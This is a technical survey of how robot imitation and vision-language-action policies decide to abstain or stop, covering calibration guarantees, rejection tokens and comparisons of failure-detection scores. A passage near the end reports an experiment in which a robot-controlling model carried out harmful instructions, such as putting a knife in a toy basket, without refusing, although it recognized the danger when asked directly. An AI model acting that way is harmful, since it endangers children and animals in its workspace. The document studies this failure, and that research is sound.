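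SeqRejectron doesn't need failed rollouts, but it needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, without the action commands. For a robot arm, these could be sensor recordings of an operator controlling it in the new kitchen. The simplest version also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. For experts who vary, Goel and colleagues compare whole action distributions and stop the policy once the accumulated difference is too large. Two policies that each use both handles equally often would then agree, as they do under velocity-field disagreement.

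### What would a gambler bet on?

For a tokenized policy, an engineer could add an abstain output to each token's 256 bins and train with the gambler's loss and a payoff of $o$. The loss would still treat neighboring bins as rivals. If $k$ bins are equally likely and the gambler bets $b$ on each, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

$$o\,b + (1 - kb) = 1 + b(o-k).$$

With $k$ equally likely bins, the best strategy is to bet everything if $o > k$ and reserve everything if $o < k$. If $o = 2$ and three bins are equally likely, the policy should abstain completely, even if the bins are adjacent and their actions would move the arm to within a fraction of a millimeter of the same place. Rewarding near misses would fix this case, but would not help when two good grasps are far apart.

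A designer must also choose between one abstain option per token and one per action. With one per token, OpenVLA would have seven chances to abstain from each action, and it makes little sense to abstain on the gripper and still move the arm. A single option before the first token avoids this, but the bet is then on a whole sequence, and an ideal gambler bets nothing unless some sequence has a probability above $1/o$. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, the payoff $o$ must exceed about 2.1 for a single seven-token action and about 365 for a chunk of eight actions. With FAST, the right payoff would also vary with the number of tokens in the chunk.

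For a flow policy, the gambler's loss depends on the units of the action. Comparing the policy's density with a reference, such as a uniform distribution over the workspace, cancels the units but makes the loss depend on an arbitrary choice of reference. For a gripper position with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each direction, the density at the center is about 7,900 times that of a uniform distribution over a cube with 50 cm sides. If the sides are 25 cm, the ratio is about 990. The task doesn't determine which cube to use, so there is no natural choice of odds.

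The odds do have a clear meaning if the policy bets on whether the rollout will succeed. With a payoff of 1.25, it bets on success only when the probability of success is above 0.8. This is Chow's rule again, and the method once more needs recorded failures.

### Tokens for refusing an instruction

The closest published robot model, *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has a rejection token but learns it from a different kind of label. It combines a vision-language model with a diffusion policy. The language model outputs either an action token, whose features guide the diffusion policy, or a rejection token, which becomes a vector of zeros and stops the action. RationalVLA learned to reject from about 14,000 defective instructions, such as requests to push an orange block when there is none, or to do something unsafe or physically impossible.

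The test gave a defective instruction, then a sequence of five ordinary tasks with unfamiliar wording. RationalVLA completed 2.26 of the five on average. The best alternative, in which GPT-4o screened instructions for a separate diffusion policy, completed 1.30. But most of this lead doesn't come from rejection. Without the defective instruction, the averages were 2.48 and 1.42, so adding it reduced the number of tasks each system completed by about 9%. It reduced the number for the diffusion policy alone by 38%, even after fine-tuning to stay still when the instruction was defective. Screening clearly helps, but by this measure the trained token was no better at it than GPT-4o.

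The token indicates whether an instruction makes sense in the scene. Training doesn't teach the policy to reject when the instruction is sensible but the robot is about to miss the grasp.

Even for impossible instructions, imitation can teach a model to give up too early. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave navigation agents a "not found" action for when the target object isn't in the room. An agent must search before it can use this action correctly, but many search paths are reasonable and nothing marks when a search is complete. Agents that imitated reference searches tended to declare the object missing before searching properly. An abstain token for manipulation could have the same problem if the demonstrations don't show what evidence justified stopping.

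### A fixed reward for stopping

Work on language models comes closer to abstention based on a model's own chance of failing. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, add an abstention token to a model that reasons step by step through mathematics problems. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining at any point earns a fixed reward $r$. If the model abstains on a share $\alpha$ of problems and its accuracy on the rest is $S$, its average reward is

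$$\alpha r + (1-\alpha) S.$$

Their rule is to abstain as soon as the value $V_t$, the probability that the final answer will be right given the text so far, drops below $r$. They prove that if $V_t$ is known exactly, this rule does at least as well on average as always finishing.

A two-layer network takes the last layer's hidden features at each token and estimates $V_t$, and generation stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. This is nearly the same design as *SAFE*, applied to text instead of movement. The language model itself doesn't learn to output an "abstain" token. Davidov and colleagues also tried fine-tuning it to do so, but the result was often no better than never abstaining. As with SelectiveNet, the model's features contained information that its own rejection output didn't use.

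On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Microsoft's small Phi-3 model solved 16% of the problems when it had to answer all of them. When it abstained on 90%, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% using the best method that decided at a fixed point. For a Qwen model that solved 43% without abstaining, the figures were 91% and 75%. The probe also transferred well between OlympiadBench and a set of grade-school problems.

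### What a robot version would need

A robot version would need to estimate the probability of success at each moment, which detectors trained on labeled rollouts already do. Training such a detector takes more resources than training one for mathematics, where a program can check thousands of answers without risking physical damage.

The rule would also need to change, because it ignores the value of waiting. Suppose success is worth 1, stopping is worth 0.6, and a robot is about to try a grasp that works half the time and guarantees success if it does. Under the rule, the robot stops at once, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. But if it tries the grasp and can still stop safely after a miss, it gets 1 half the time and 0.6 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Davidov and colleagues recognize that waiting can help, and prove their rule optimal only for a model that already writes the best possible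 answer. Waiting doesn't help such a model, because adding a token has only one possible result. It can still help a robot with the best possible policy, because the robot can't be sure whether an object will slip.

The reward for stopping can't be constant either. If a missed grasp would knock over a glass, stopping afterwards may be worth almost nothing, in which case the robot in the example should stop before it tries. Davidov and colleagues leave situation-dependent rewards to future work.

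Finally, a robot policy has to turn an abstain token into a movement. *HazardArena* (2026) implements refusal as a command to hold still, optionally with the gripper open, and applies it mainly before the robot commits to an action because later interventions can be physically unstable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, show that stopping late can fail badly. They trained versions of OpenVLA-OFT not to do a prohibited task, then let the original policy start the task and handed control to the trained versions partway through. Some versions never turned on a stove when they were in control from the start, but turned it on every time after a handover. Others left a task unfinished by dropping the bottle they were holding.

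SAFI teaches the policy to hold still instead. Throughout the demonstrations of a prohibited task, it replaces the arm's movement with zero motion and keeps the gripper command unchanged. It doesn't alter the demonstrations of permitted tasks. After a handover, the policy completed the prohibited task 1.3% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and dropped nothing. On two suites, it still succeeded in 97% and 93% of its attempts at permitted tasks, within about two points of the original.

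SAFI responds to a list of prohibited tasks rather than to uncertainty. But the same training could use holding still as the target action in the moments before recorded failures, which would give a policy close to a learned abstain action. This would require recordings of failures and would suit only tasks in which holding still is safe. SAFI's developers check that holding is safe first by running a scripted hold from each candidate state.

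## How does a score become a decision to stop?

A threshold set on held-out cases can come with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee can limit a classifier's error rate among accepted answers, but for a robot it usually limits only false alarms.

### The 2017 guarantee for classifiers

Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted a threshold that keeps selective risk below a target with a chosen probability, $1 - \delta$. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), takes a trained classifier, a confidence score and $m$ held-out labeled images.

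Suppose a candidate threshold accepts $n$ of these images and the classifier mislabels $e$ of them. The observed error rate, $e/n$, might be low by luck. SGR therefore looks for the highest true error rate $b$ that is still plausible, by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'.$$

The left side is the chance of $e$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. With $\delta' = 0.001$ and no errors, $b$ is 6.7% for 100 accepted images and 0.7% for 1,000.

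SGR searches for the threshold by repeated halving, accepting more images when $b$ is below the target and fewer when it is above. Each try is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck, so SGR divides $\delta$ by the number of tries, $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$, which is 15 for 25,000 images.

The best-known result is for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's top five predictions. SGR guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability. The network answered on 59% of separate test images, and 1.9% of those answers were wrong.

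The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, as long as new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. With a useless score, SGR has to reject nearly everything or report a bound above the target.

### Fifty chances for a false alarm

If each of the 50 checks in a rollout had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check.

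Real checks aren't independent, because consecutive camera images are nearly the same. With a 1% rate per check, the rate per rollout could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. Calibrating on whole rollouts solves this problem.

One way is to use each rollout's maximum score. An alarm goes off at some point exactly when the maximum passes the threshold, so a single comparison covers the whole rollout. In their 2025 paper on FIPER, Römer and colleagues take the maximum from each of $M$ successful rollouts and set the threshold at the

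$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil\text{-th smallest.}$$

This is conformal prediction. If a new success resembles the old ones, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ places in the ranking. With 19 rollouts and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima, and a new success exceeds it with probability 1/20. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses this setting. The rule also works for scores that add up over time, such as STAC, because a running total that has crossed the threshold is still above it at the end (*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, 2026).

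A 5% bound on the false-alarm rate requires at least nineteen calibration rollouts. For two real tasks, Römer and colleagues had only ten, which can support a bound no lower than about 9%, yet they averaged their results over targets from 10% down to 1%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for small samples, so it calls its false-alarm level approximate.

Even with enough rollouts, the bound applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With the threshold at the largest of 19 maxima, there is a 14% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. SGR gives a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability for the set actually collected. An engineer using the largest maximum would need 59 successful rollouts to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

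### Thresholds that change over time

A constant threshold has to allow for the most uncertain moment of a normal rollout. Suppose that in successful rollouts the score averages 1 while the arm reaches and 5 while it grasps, and stays within 1 of those averages. The threshold then has to be about 6, so a score of 4 during the reach raises no alarm, even though the score in a successful reach is at most 2.

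A time-varying band fixes this. It uses half of the successful rollouts to compute the average score $\mu(t)$ at each moment. For each rollout in the other half, it finds the largest deviation from that average, and then takes a high quantile $k$ of these deviations. The threshold is

$$\gamma_t = \mu(t) + k\,s(t),$$

where $s(t)$ can make the band wider at moments when scores normally vary more. In the example, with $s(t) = 1$, the threshold is 2 during the reach and 6 during the grasp. Because $k$ comes from the largest deviation in each whole rollout, the bound again covers all the checks together. One drawback is that a slow but successful rollout can leave the band just because it reaches the grasp late.

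Römer and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold at each step, which gives no guarantee for the rollout as a whole. Here is how FIPER did with each type:

| Threshold | Bounds false alarms per rollout? | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Average time of correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from maximum scores | Yes | 59% | 87% | 45% of the time limit |
| Time-varying band | Yes | 72% | 84% | 47% |
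| Separate threshold at each step | No | 91% | 65% | 30% |

FIPER's best-known results come from the last row. The guaranteed thresholds missed between 28% and 41% of failures and raised their alarms later.

They also raised false alarms in 13% and 16% of successes, although the targets averaged 5.5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because many of the test rollouts took place in altered scenes, while the calibration rollouts all came from familiar ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior also break the theorem's assumption. New tasks break it as well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) has no rollouts from the unseen tasks when it calibrates its band, so its bound is only approximate on those tasks.

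### The bound says nothing about missed failures

Both methods use only successful rollouts, so they limit only how often a successful rollout triggers an alarm. A detector that never raises an alarm satisfies any such bound.

Limiting missed failures requires examples of failure. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate a warning system on unsafe situations so that it misses at most a share $\epsilon$ of them. The method needs about $1/\epsilon$ examples, and they tested it on driver warnings and robotic grasping. By the same counting as before, if an engineer records 19 failures and sets the threshold at the lowest of their maximum scores, a new failure will stay below it with a probability of at most 5%. As with a trained failure detector, the failures needed are slow to collect from a good policy.

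A low threshold may cause false alarms on most successful runs. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reduced false alarms for a simulated quadcopter by adding safe trajectories to 25 unsafe ones, and the limit on missed warnings still held.

Neither bound controls selective risk, because that also depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose a detector flags 5% of successes and 60% of failures. If the policy fails 30% of the time, 15% of the rollouts without an alarm are failures. If a new kitchen raises the failure rate to 60%, that share rises to 39%, even if the detector still flags the same percentages of successes and failures.

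### BOKBO: execute or abstain

Some VLA systems generate several candidate action chunks and execute the one a separate scorer prefers, even if every candidate is unsafe. In *BOKBO* (May 2026), Singh, Happi and colleagues add a gate that can reject the chosen candidate. They aim for a bound on what the robot executes.

The main tests used OpenVLA-OFT on simulated LIBERO tasks, with eight candidates per decision. Each candidate was the policy's own action plus random noise:

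$$a_k = a_0 + \sigma\,\xi_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is a list of standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ ranged from 0.02 to 0.20. A violation nearly always meant too much contact force. A fixed limit of 50 newtons would have flagged 45% of candidates, and even 92% of expert demonstrations with the butter. Singh and colleagues therefore set the limit for each task 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of the demonstrations, with a minimum of 50. This reduced the violation rate to 8.6%.

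They compared three scores for the gate. Two are by-products of generating candidates: the policy's log probability for the chosen action and the largest distance between any two candidates. The third comes from a small network trained to predict violations from camera features, the robot's state, the actions and the task.

They also tried generating candidates by sampling the policy's action tokens at different temperatures instead of adding noise. These are the sizes of the rank correlations:

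| Score | Violations, added noise | Noise level $\sigma$ | Violations, token sampling | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy confidence | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Candidate disagreement | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Trained predictor | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The table shows correlations without their signs because the paper reports every correlation with violations as negative, even for the predictor, whose high scores should mean more violations.

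The 0.98 for disagreement follows almost directly from the setup. The difference between two candidates is $\sigma(\xi_i - \xi_j)$, so ten times the noise puts them ten times as far apart in any scene. With token sampling, the spread also depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the free scores recover some information about violations. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of artificial noise, but it isn't evidence against using the variance of actions that a flow policy generates from its own starting noise.

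Singh and colleagues set a 5% target for the violation rate among executed actions and repeated the test on many random splits of the data. With the trained predictor, the robot executed 78% of decisions, and the median violation rate was 2.7%. The rate stayed within the target on 86% of splits with the predictor, 15% with policy confidence and 12% with disagreement. With token sampling, the share of splits within the target rose to 49% for policy confidence.

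Reported task success also rose from 68% to 70%. Abstaining can't make more attempts succeed, so the 70% is presumably the rate among executed decisions. In that case, only about 55% of all decisions led to success.

The gate was less reliable outside the conditions it was calibrated for. At a noise level of 0.25, just above the calibrated range, the violation rate was 8.7%. On three tasks the predictor had not trained on, the median violation rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. Singh and colleagues count the bound as met on two of the three, but all three medians are above 5%.

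### Does BOKBO's theorem hold?

BOKBO sets its threshold by counting the held-out decisions that the gate would execute and that cause a violation. The share of all held-out decisions that meet both conditions has to stay just below the target $\varepsilon$. (The printed formula takes the lowest threshold that satisfies this, which would execute nothing, so it must mean the highest.) This bounds the joint rate:

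$$\Pr(\text{execute and violate}) \leq \varepsilon.$$

The theorem, however, is stated as a bound on the violation rate among executed actions, $\Pr(\text{violate} \mid \text{execute}) \leq \varepsilon$. This rate equals the joint rate divided by coverage, so a joint bound of 5% allows a rate of 6.4% at 78% coverage and 10% at 50% coverage.

The error is clear when the score is useless. Suppose the gate executes a random 58% of decisions and the policy's violation rate is 8.6%. The joint rate of execution and violation is then 5%, which satisfies the calibration rule, but 8.6% of executed actions are still violations. The theorem assumes nothing about score quality, so it should apply to this gate too. The poor results for the two free scores also fit this explanation.

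With the trained predictor, the measured rates stayed below 5% because the joint rate was well below the target. A violation rate of 2.7% at 78% coverage gives a joint rate of 2.1%, less than half the target.

The proof relies on conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The joint rate qualifies, because executing more actions can only add violations. The rate given execution doesn't, since it falls whenever the gate adds a safe action. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly for such losses. For selective classification, he uses this loss instead:

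$$\ell = \mathbb{1}\{\text{accepted and wrong}\} - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{accepted}\} + \alpha.$$

The loss is $\alpha$ when the system abstains, 0 when it accepts a right answer, and 1 when it accepts a wrong one. The average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the error rate among accepted cases is at most $\alpha$.

Angelopoulos proves that choosing the lowest confidence threshold that satisfies this on $n$ held-out cases gives an error rate of at most

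$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places the threshold can move in the ranking when one case is removed. With 375 cases, $\alpha = 0.05$ and an average $K$ of 3, the extra term is 1.5 percentage points. A good ranking keeps $K$ small. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) starts from nearly the same loss but settles for a guarantee that holds only as the number of held-out cases grows.

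SGR bounds the violation rate among executed decisions, so BOKBO could have used it, provided the decisions are independent. But the bound is conservative with small samples. If a threshold executes 300 of 375 held-out decisions and 9 of those cause violations, the observed rate is 3%, but SGR can guarantee only that the true rate is at most about 6.5%, with 95% probability.

### What does the robot do instead?

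Halting is the simplest response to an alarm, and it suits a robot arm in free space. But if the arm halts while pouring from a jug, the jug stays tilted and keeps pouring.

Handing control to a person or another policy avoids this, but only if the alarm comes early enough. It also helps only if whoever takes over can do better, as tests of referral to a stronger policy show. Asking a person a question takes the least effort from them, but no answer will help a robot that can't make the grasp. The right response therefore depends on why the robot is uncertain, which can't be determined from a single score.

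*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that chooses between acting, asking and handing over control. A diffusion policy proposes ten plans, and a world model predicts the future camera images each would produce. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words. A second vision-language model then assigns a probability that each distinct outcome matches the instruction, and a probability to "none of the above".

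The system keeps every option whose probability is above a calibrated cutoff. One of their illustrations has a robot inserting a block into a table with several holes:

| Instruction | Fails to insert | Back left hole | Back right hole | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back left hole | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Executes |
| Hole on the user's dominant-hand side | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Asks "left or right?" |
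| Front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Requests a human correction |

If one plan remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks for help. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes control, and the correction becomes training data for a small network that adjusts the policy's actions.

Vision-language models tend to be overconfident about such choices. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is. It then rates the options under each meaning, and the system averages the ratings. If all ten plans use the right-hand hole, "none of the above" still gets some probability because the user might be left-handed.

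The cutoff comes from 80 labeled task sequences. A task calls the verifier two or three times, and each call depends on the earlier ones, so calibration uses the lowest probability any correct option received in the sequence. This is the same idea as taking a rollout's maximum uncertainty. With a target of 85%, the set should contain every correct option in at least 85% of new cases.

In one task, a real arm put a cup in one of two bins. These are the outcomes for 20 ambiguous instructions:

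| System | Right action | Wrong action | Needed request for help | Unneeded request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier without calibration | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Calibrated, with questions | 13 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Calibrated, after learning from corrections | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Calibration and questions reduced selective risk, the failure rate among cases in which the robot acted, from 44% to 13%. After learning from corrections, the robot succeeded more often but no longer asked for help, and its selective risk rose to 20%. With 20 trials per condition, that increase could be chance.

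For their guarantee, Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. If the world model predicts a firm grasp where the real cup would slip, the verifier can assign high confidence to a plan that fails. The system checks only before each phase of the task, so it needs a separate failure detector to catch a slip during a phase.

### Confident but harmful

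These methods stop a robot that is unsure or likely to fail, but they give no reason to stop one that can competently do something harmful. For example, if a robot is told to put a knife in a toy basket and the label records only whether it followed the instruction, doing so counts as a success. A better failure detector would therefore be more likely to let it continue.

Models often fail to abstain even when given ordinary bad instructions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models that plan for robots on 6,069 instructions that were ambiguous, impossible or based on a false premise. Without special prompting, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which is designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%, but better prompting raised this to 93.6%. Every instruction in the set called for abstention, so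 these rates don't show how often the prompted model would refuse a reasonable request.

In an October 2026 experiment, *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) tested harmful instructions and harmless controls on GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a low-cost robot arm by choosing one motion at a time. The harmful instructions were to put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter and a knife in a toy basket, with five trials each. The model refused none of the 15 trials. It completed four, three with the vitamins and one with the chocolate, and failed the other 11 because of poor manipulation.

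The model could stop by using a "give up" command, meant for goals that couldn't be achieved. It used this command in every failed attempt, and the stated reason was always a manipulation problem, never the danger. Across 464 calls, the harm appeared three times in its notes and reasoning summaries.

Grover then gave the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless versions, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. So the model could recognize the danger, but the control loop prompted it only for the next motion. Grover didn't measure a confidence score, but lowering the threshold for giving up would probably have stopped clumsy attempts before dangerous ones.

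With 15 trials, the 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from 0% to 20%. Grover tested one model on one arm, and didn't try simply adding a safety reminder to the control prompt. The check also ran on images recorded before the first motion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the check would catch a danger that appears later, such as a child reaching into the basket while the arm is moving.

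## Which scores hold up when they are compared?

Any threshold works better with a score that ranks failures well, so an engineer has to choose a score. Papers that introduce a new detector usually test it against older ones, and the same few baselines appear repeatedly, but which of them performs best varies from paper to paper.

### The same baselines in different studies

Action-chunk entropy (ACE) and sample variance measure how widely a policy's sampled actions spread. STAC measures whether successive plans agree. Random network distillation (RND) and logpZO measure how unfamiliar an observation is. Higher is better throughout this table, but only numbers in the same row are comparable:

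| Study | Measure | ACE | STAC | RND | logpZO | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, simulation | Top-three finishes out of 16 | – | 9 | 10 | 11 | – |
| FIPER paper, five tasks | Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | – | 0.67 | – | – |
| *SAFE*, unseen tasks | AUROC | – | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Lee and Har, LIBERO-PRO | AUROC | 0.84 | – | – | – | 0.81 |
| Rao and colleagues, eight settings | Share of failures caught | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | – | – |
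| Römer and colleagues, 2026 | Balanced accuracy | 0.61 | below 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | – |
| Seligmann and colleagues, X-VLA on real tasks | Precision-recall area | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.90 | – |
| Seligmann and colleagues, pi0.5 on real tasks | Precision-recall area | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | – |

The *SAFE* row averages the three policies on which all four scores ran, and its versions of RND and logpZO also used recorded failures.

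STAC beats ACE in two of the four rows that include both, and loses in the other two. ACE clearly beats RND in the paper that introduced ACE, but trails it slightly in a later paper with the same lead author. logpZO does slightly better than RND in four of five comparisons, which is the most consistent pattern but still weak evidence for choosing a detector.

### One score, two policies

STAC varies the most. With X-VLA, its precision-recall area was 0.35 when the robot stacked blocks and 0.98 when it nested cups. Guessing would give an area about equal to the failure rate, which was 54% for the blocks, so 0.35 is worse than guessing. How much worse can an area get? If a share $p$ of rollouts fail and the score ranks every success as more suspicious than every failure, the area is about

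$$1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\ln(1-p).$$

Here is that minimum next to STAC's results from Seligmann and colleagues:

| Task | X-VLA failure rate | Lowest possible area | STAC with X-VLA | pi0.5 failure rate | STAC with pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 54% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Drawer | 29% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 28% | 0.72 |
| Cups | 47% | 0.28 | 0.98 | 31% | 0.61 |
| Kitchen | 45% | 0.27 | 0.30 | 53% | 0.92 |
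| T-shaped objects | 79% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 68% | 0.87 |
| Mixer | 66% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 36% | 0.70 |

On five of the six tasks, STAC ranked X-VLA's rollouts almost exactly backwards. This is worse than an uninformative score, which would give a result near the failure rate.

The cause may be how the robot behaves after it succeeds. Every rollout ran to the time limit, so a robot that had finished its task returned to its home position and stood still. In this test, STAC set its kernel width from the typical distance between samples, which can magnify tiny differences between the plans of a motionless arm. VLA-FAIL's own consistency score, ACC, has a safeguard against this. This explanation is a guess, though, and it doesn't account for the cups.

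Their simulated results on LIBERO-Plus suggest the opposite, with an average area of 1.00 for STAC on X-VLA and 0.45 on pi0.5. But those results contradict each other, so the real-robot results are the safer guide. On the LIBERO-10 suite, STAC has an area of 1.00 with X-VLA, meaning that practically every failure ranks above every success. Yet with a threshold, it caught only 36% of failures, and 15% of its alarms were false.

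STAC's performance also depended on the policy in *SAFE*, where its AUROC on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks was 0.85 for pi0-FAST and 0.48 for pi0.

### Why the rankings change

Two papers sometimes use the same name for different scores. ACE had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 on PushT in the FIPER paper and 0.55 in the 2026 paper by Römer and colleagues. The original method bases the size of its grid cells on earlier successful rollouts, while the later version makes each cell 3% as wide as the range of the current samples. If every distance between the samples doubles, the cell width doubles too and the entropy stays the same, so the later version no longer measures how widely the samples are spread. The policies also differed, and the one in the later paper was trained on only 50 of the 206 available demonstrations.

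How well a score works also depends on the type of change in the scene. Römer and colleagues left the PushT scenes unaltered, and all four baselines had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.55 there. This is unsurprising for RND and logpZO, because there was nothing unfamiliar to detect.

Setting thresholds from only a few calibration rollouts can reverse the ranking of two scores. Seligmann and colleagues set thresholds from 20 successful rollouts at a 5% level, which puts the threshold at the highest score among the 20. A single success with an unusually high score can then make a detector miss nearly all failures. For pi0.5 on the blocks task, Mahalanobis distance had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than ACE (0.73 against 0.60), but at the threshold it caught only 3% of failures, while ACE caught 29%.

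The number of samples seems to matter less than one might expect. *SAFE* tested STAC with ten samples per decision instead of STAC's original 256. This version averaged an AUROC of 0.65, while a version with a single sample averaged 0.74.

### What LIBERO-10 rewards

Part of the evidence for velocity-field disagreement (VFD) is its correlation with failure rates across the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Keller and colleagues repeated that experiment with the released code and new training runs, and the seven older scores ranked in the same order. The numbers are therefore reliable, but they measure something less impressive than it appears.

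The policy started with demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks, so the number of demonstrations per task had a linear correlation of 0.997 with success at that point. Among nine uncertainty scores, those that best tracked success were almost exactly those that best tracked the number of demonstrations.

Before the policy received new demonstrations, its sampled actions spread more widely on the seven untrained tasks, so ACE had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the count. After ten rounds of new demonstrations, ACE's correlation had fallen to 0.21, while VFD's was still 0.82.

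A gate for individual attempts has to do something harder, which is to tell a bad starting position from a good one within the same task. Keller and colleagues ran each starting position three times and split the variation in outcomes by source:

| Source of variation | Before new demonstrations | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
| Differences between starting positions within a task | 3–7% | 20–25% |
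| Differences between runs from the same position | The rest | 44% |

Nearly half of the final variation is execution noise, which no score computed before the robot moves can predict. Suppose attempts succeed 70% of the time from half of the starting positions and 30% of the time from the other half. A score that separates the two groups perfectly still has an AUROC of only 0.70, because 30% of attempts from the better positions fail and 30% from the worse ones succeed.

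The measured AUROCs within tasks were lower still: 0.61 for the kernel-variance score KV-DEC, 0.55 for VFD and 0.54 for GU. Even ranking the positions by their outcomes in one run, then testing on the other two, achieved only 27% of the possible gain from handing attempts to a stronger policy, compared with 11% for KV-DEC and 7% for VFD. LIBERO-10 correlations are therefore good evidence that a score can find tasks that lack data, but weak evidence that it can choose which attempts to stop. The scores did much better within tasks when Keller and colleagues deliberately altered the scenes.

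### Seven scores, nearly the same decisions

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, argue that the choice of score hardly matters once a model is competent. They tested seven scores on networks that recognize what a person is doing. These are the results on EGO4D, a first-person dataset with seven activities, where the network was right 63.5% of the time:

| Score | AUROC | Same decision as softmax entropy |
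|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.666 | – |
| Softmax margin, variation ratio and least confidence | 0.666 each | 98% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 0.647 | 98% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, variance | 0.660 | 99% |
| Ensemble of three, entropy | 0.673 | 99.5% |

All seven scores had nearly identical risk-coverage curves. Setting the threshold to act only on the most confident 10% of predictions reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, whereas switching from entropy to margin changed it by less than half a percentage point. In a simple simulation, the collision rate rose from 7% to 35% as the robot acted on more of its predictions. Collision rates were about the same across four of the scores when the robot acted equally often.

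The near-equality of these seven scores probably doesn't carry over to generated actions. Four of the seven come from the same softmax output, and the rest come from the same kind of network performing the same task. The simulation also converted each of the seven activity labels to "left", "straight" or "right" using the remainder when its number was divided by three, so the robot didn't generate movements. Scores for generative policies measure quite different things, and on X-VLA's real rollouts, ACE had an area of 0.91 and STAC 0.48.

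The importance of the threshold does carry over, since changing only the type of threshold greatly altered how many failures FIPER caught.

Gaus and colleagues also withheld some EGO4D activities from training and found that the network was more confident on those than on familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.35 for detecting them. A robot policy that confidently does the wrong thing in a new situation has the same problem, and none of the seven scores was designed to solve it.

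### From detector metrics to finished tasks

Robot papers mostly report AUROC or balanced accuracy, which don't show how many tasks get done. The conversion is short. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that would fail, $d$ the share of failures the detector catches, and $s$ the share of successes it lets through. Then

$$\text{coverage} = (1-p)\,s + p\,(1-d), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{\text{coverage}}.$$

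If 70 of 100 rollouts would succeed, a detector that catches 70% of failures and passes 80% of successes lets through 56 successes and 9 failures. Coverage is 65%, and selective risk falls from 30% to 13.8%, but the number of completed tasks also falls from 70 to 56.

The next table applies published detection rates to the same imaginary policy. The rates come from different tests, so it illustrates trade-offs and isn't a ranking:

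| Detector | Failures caught | Successes passed | Balanced accuracy | Coverage | Selective risk | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 30% | 70 |
| FIPER, constant threshold | 59% | 87% | 0.73 | 73% | 17% | 61 |
| VFD | 63% | 81% | 0.72 | 68% | 16% | 57 |
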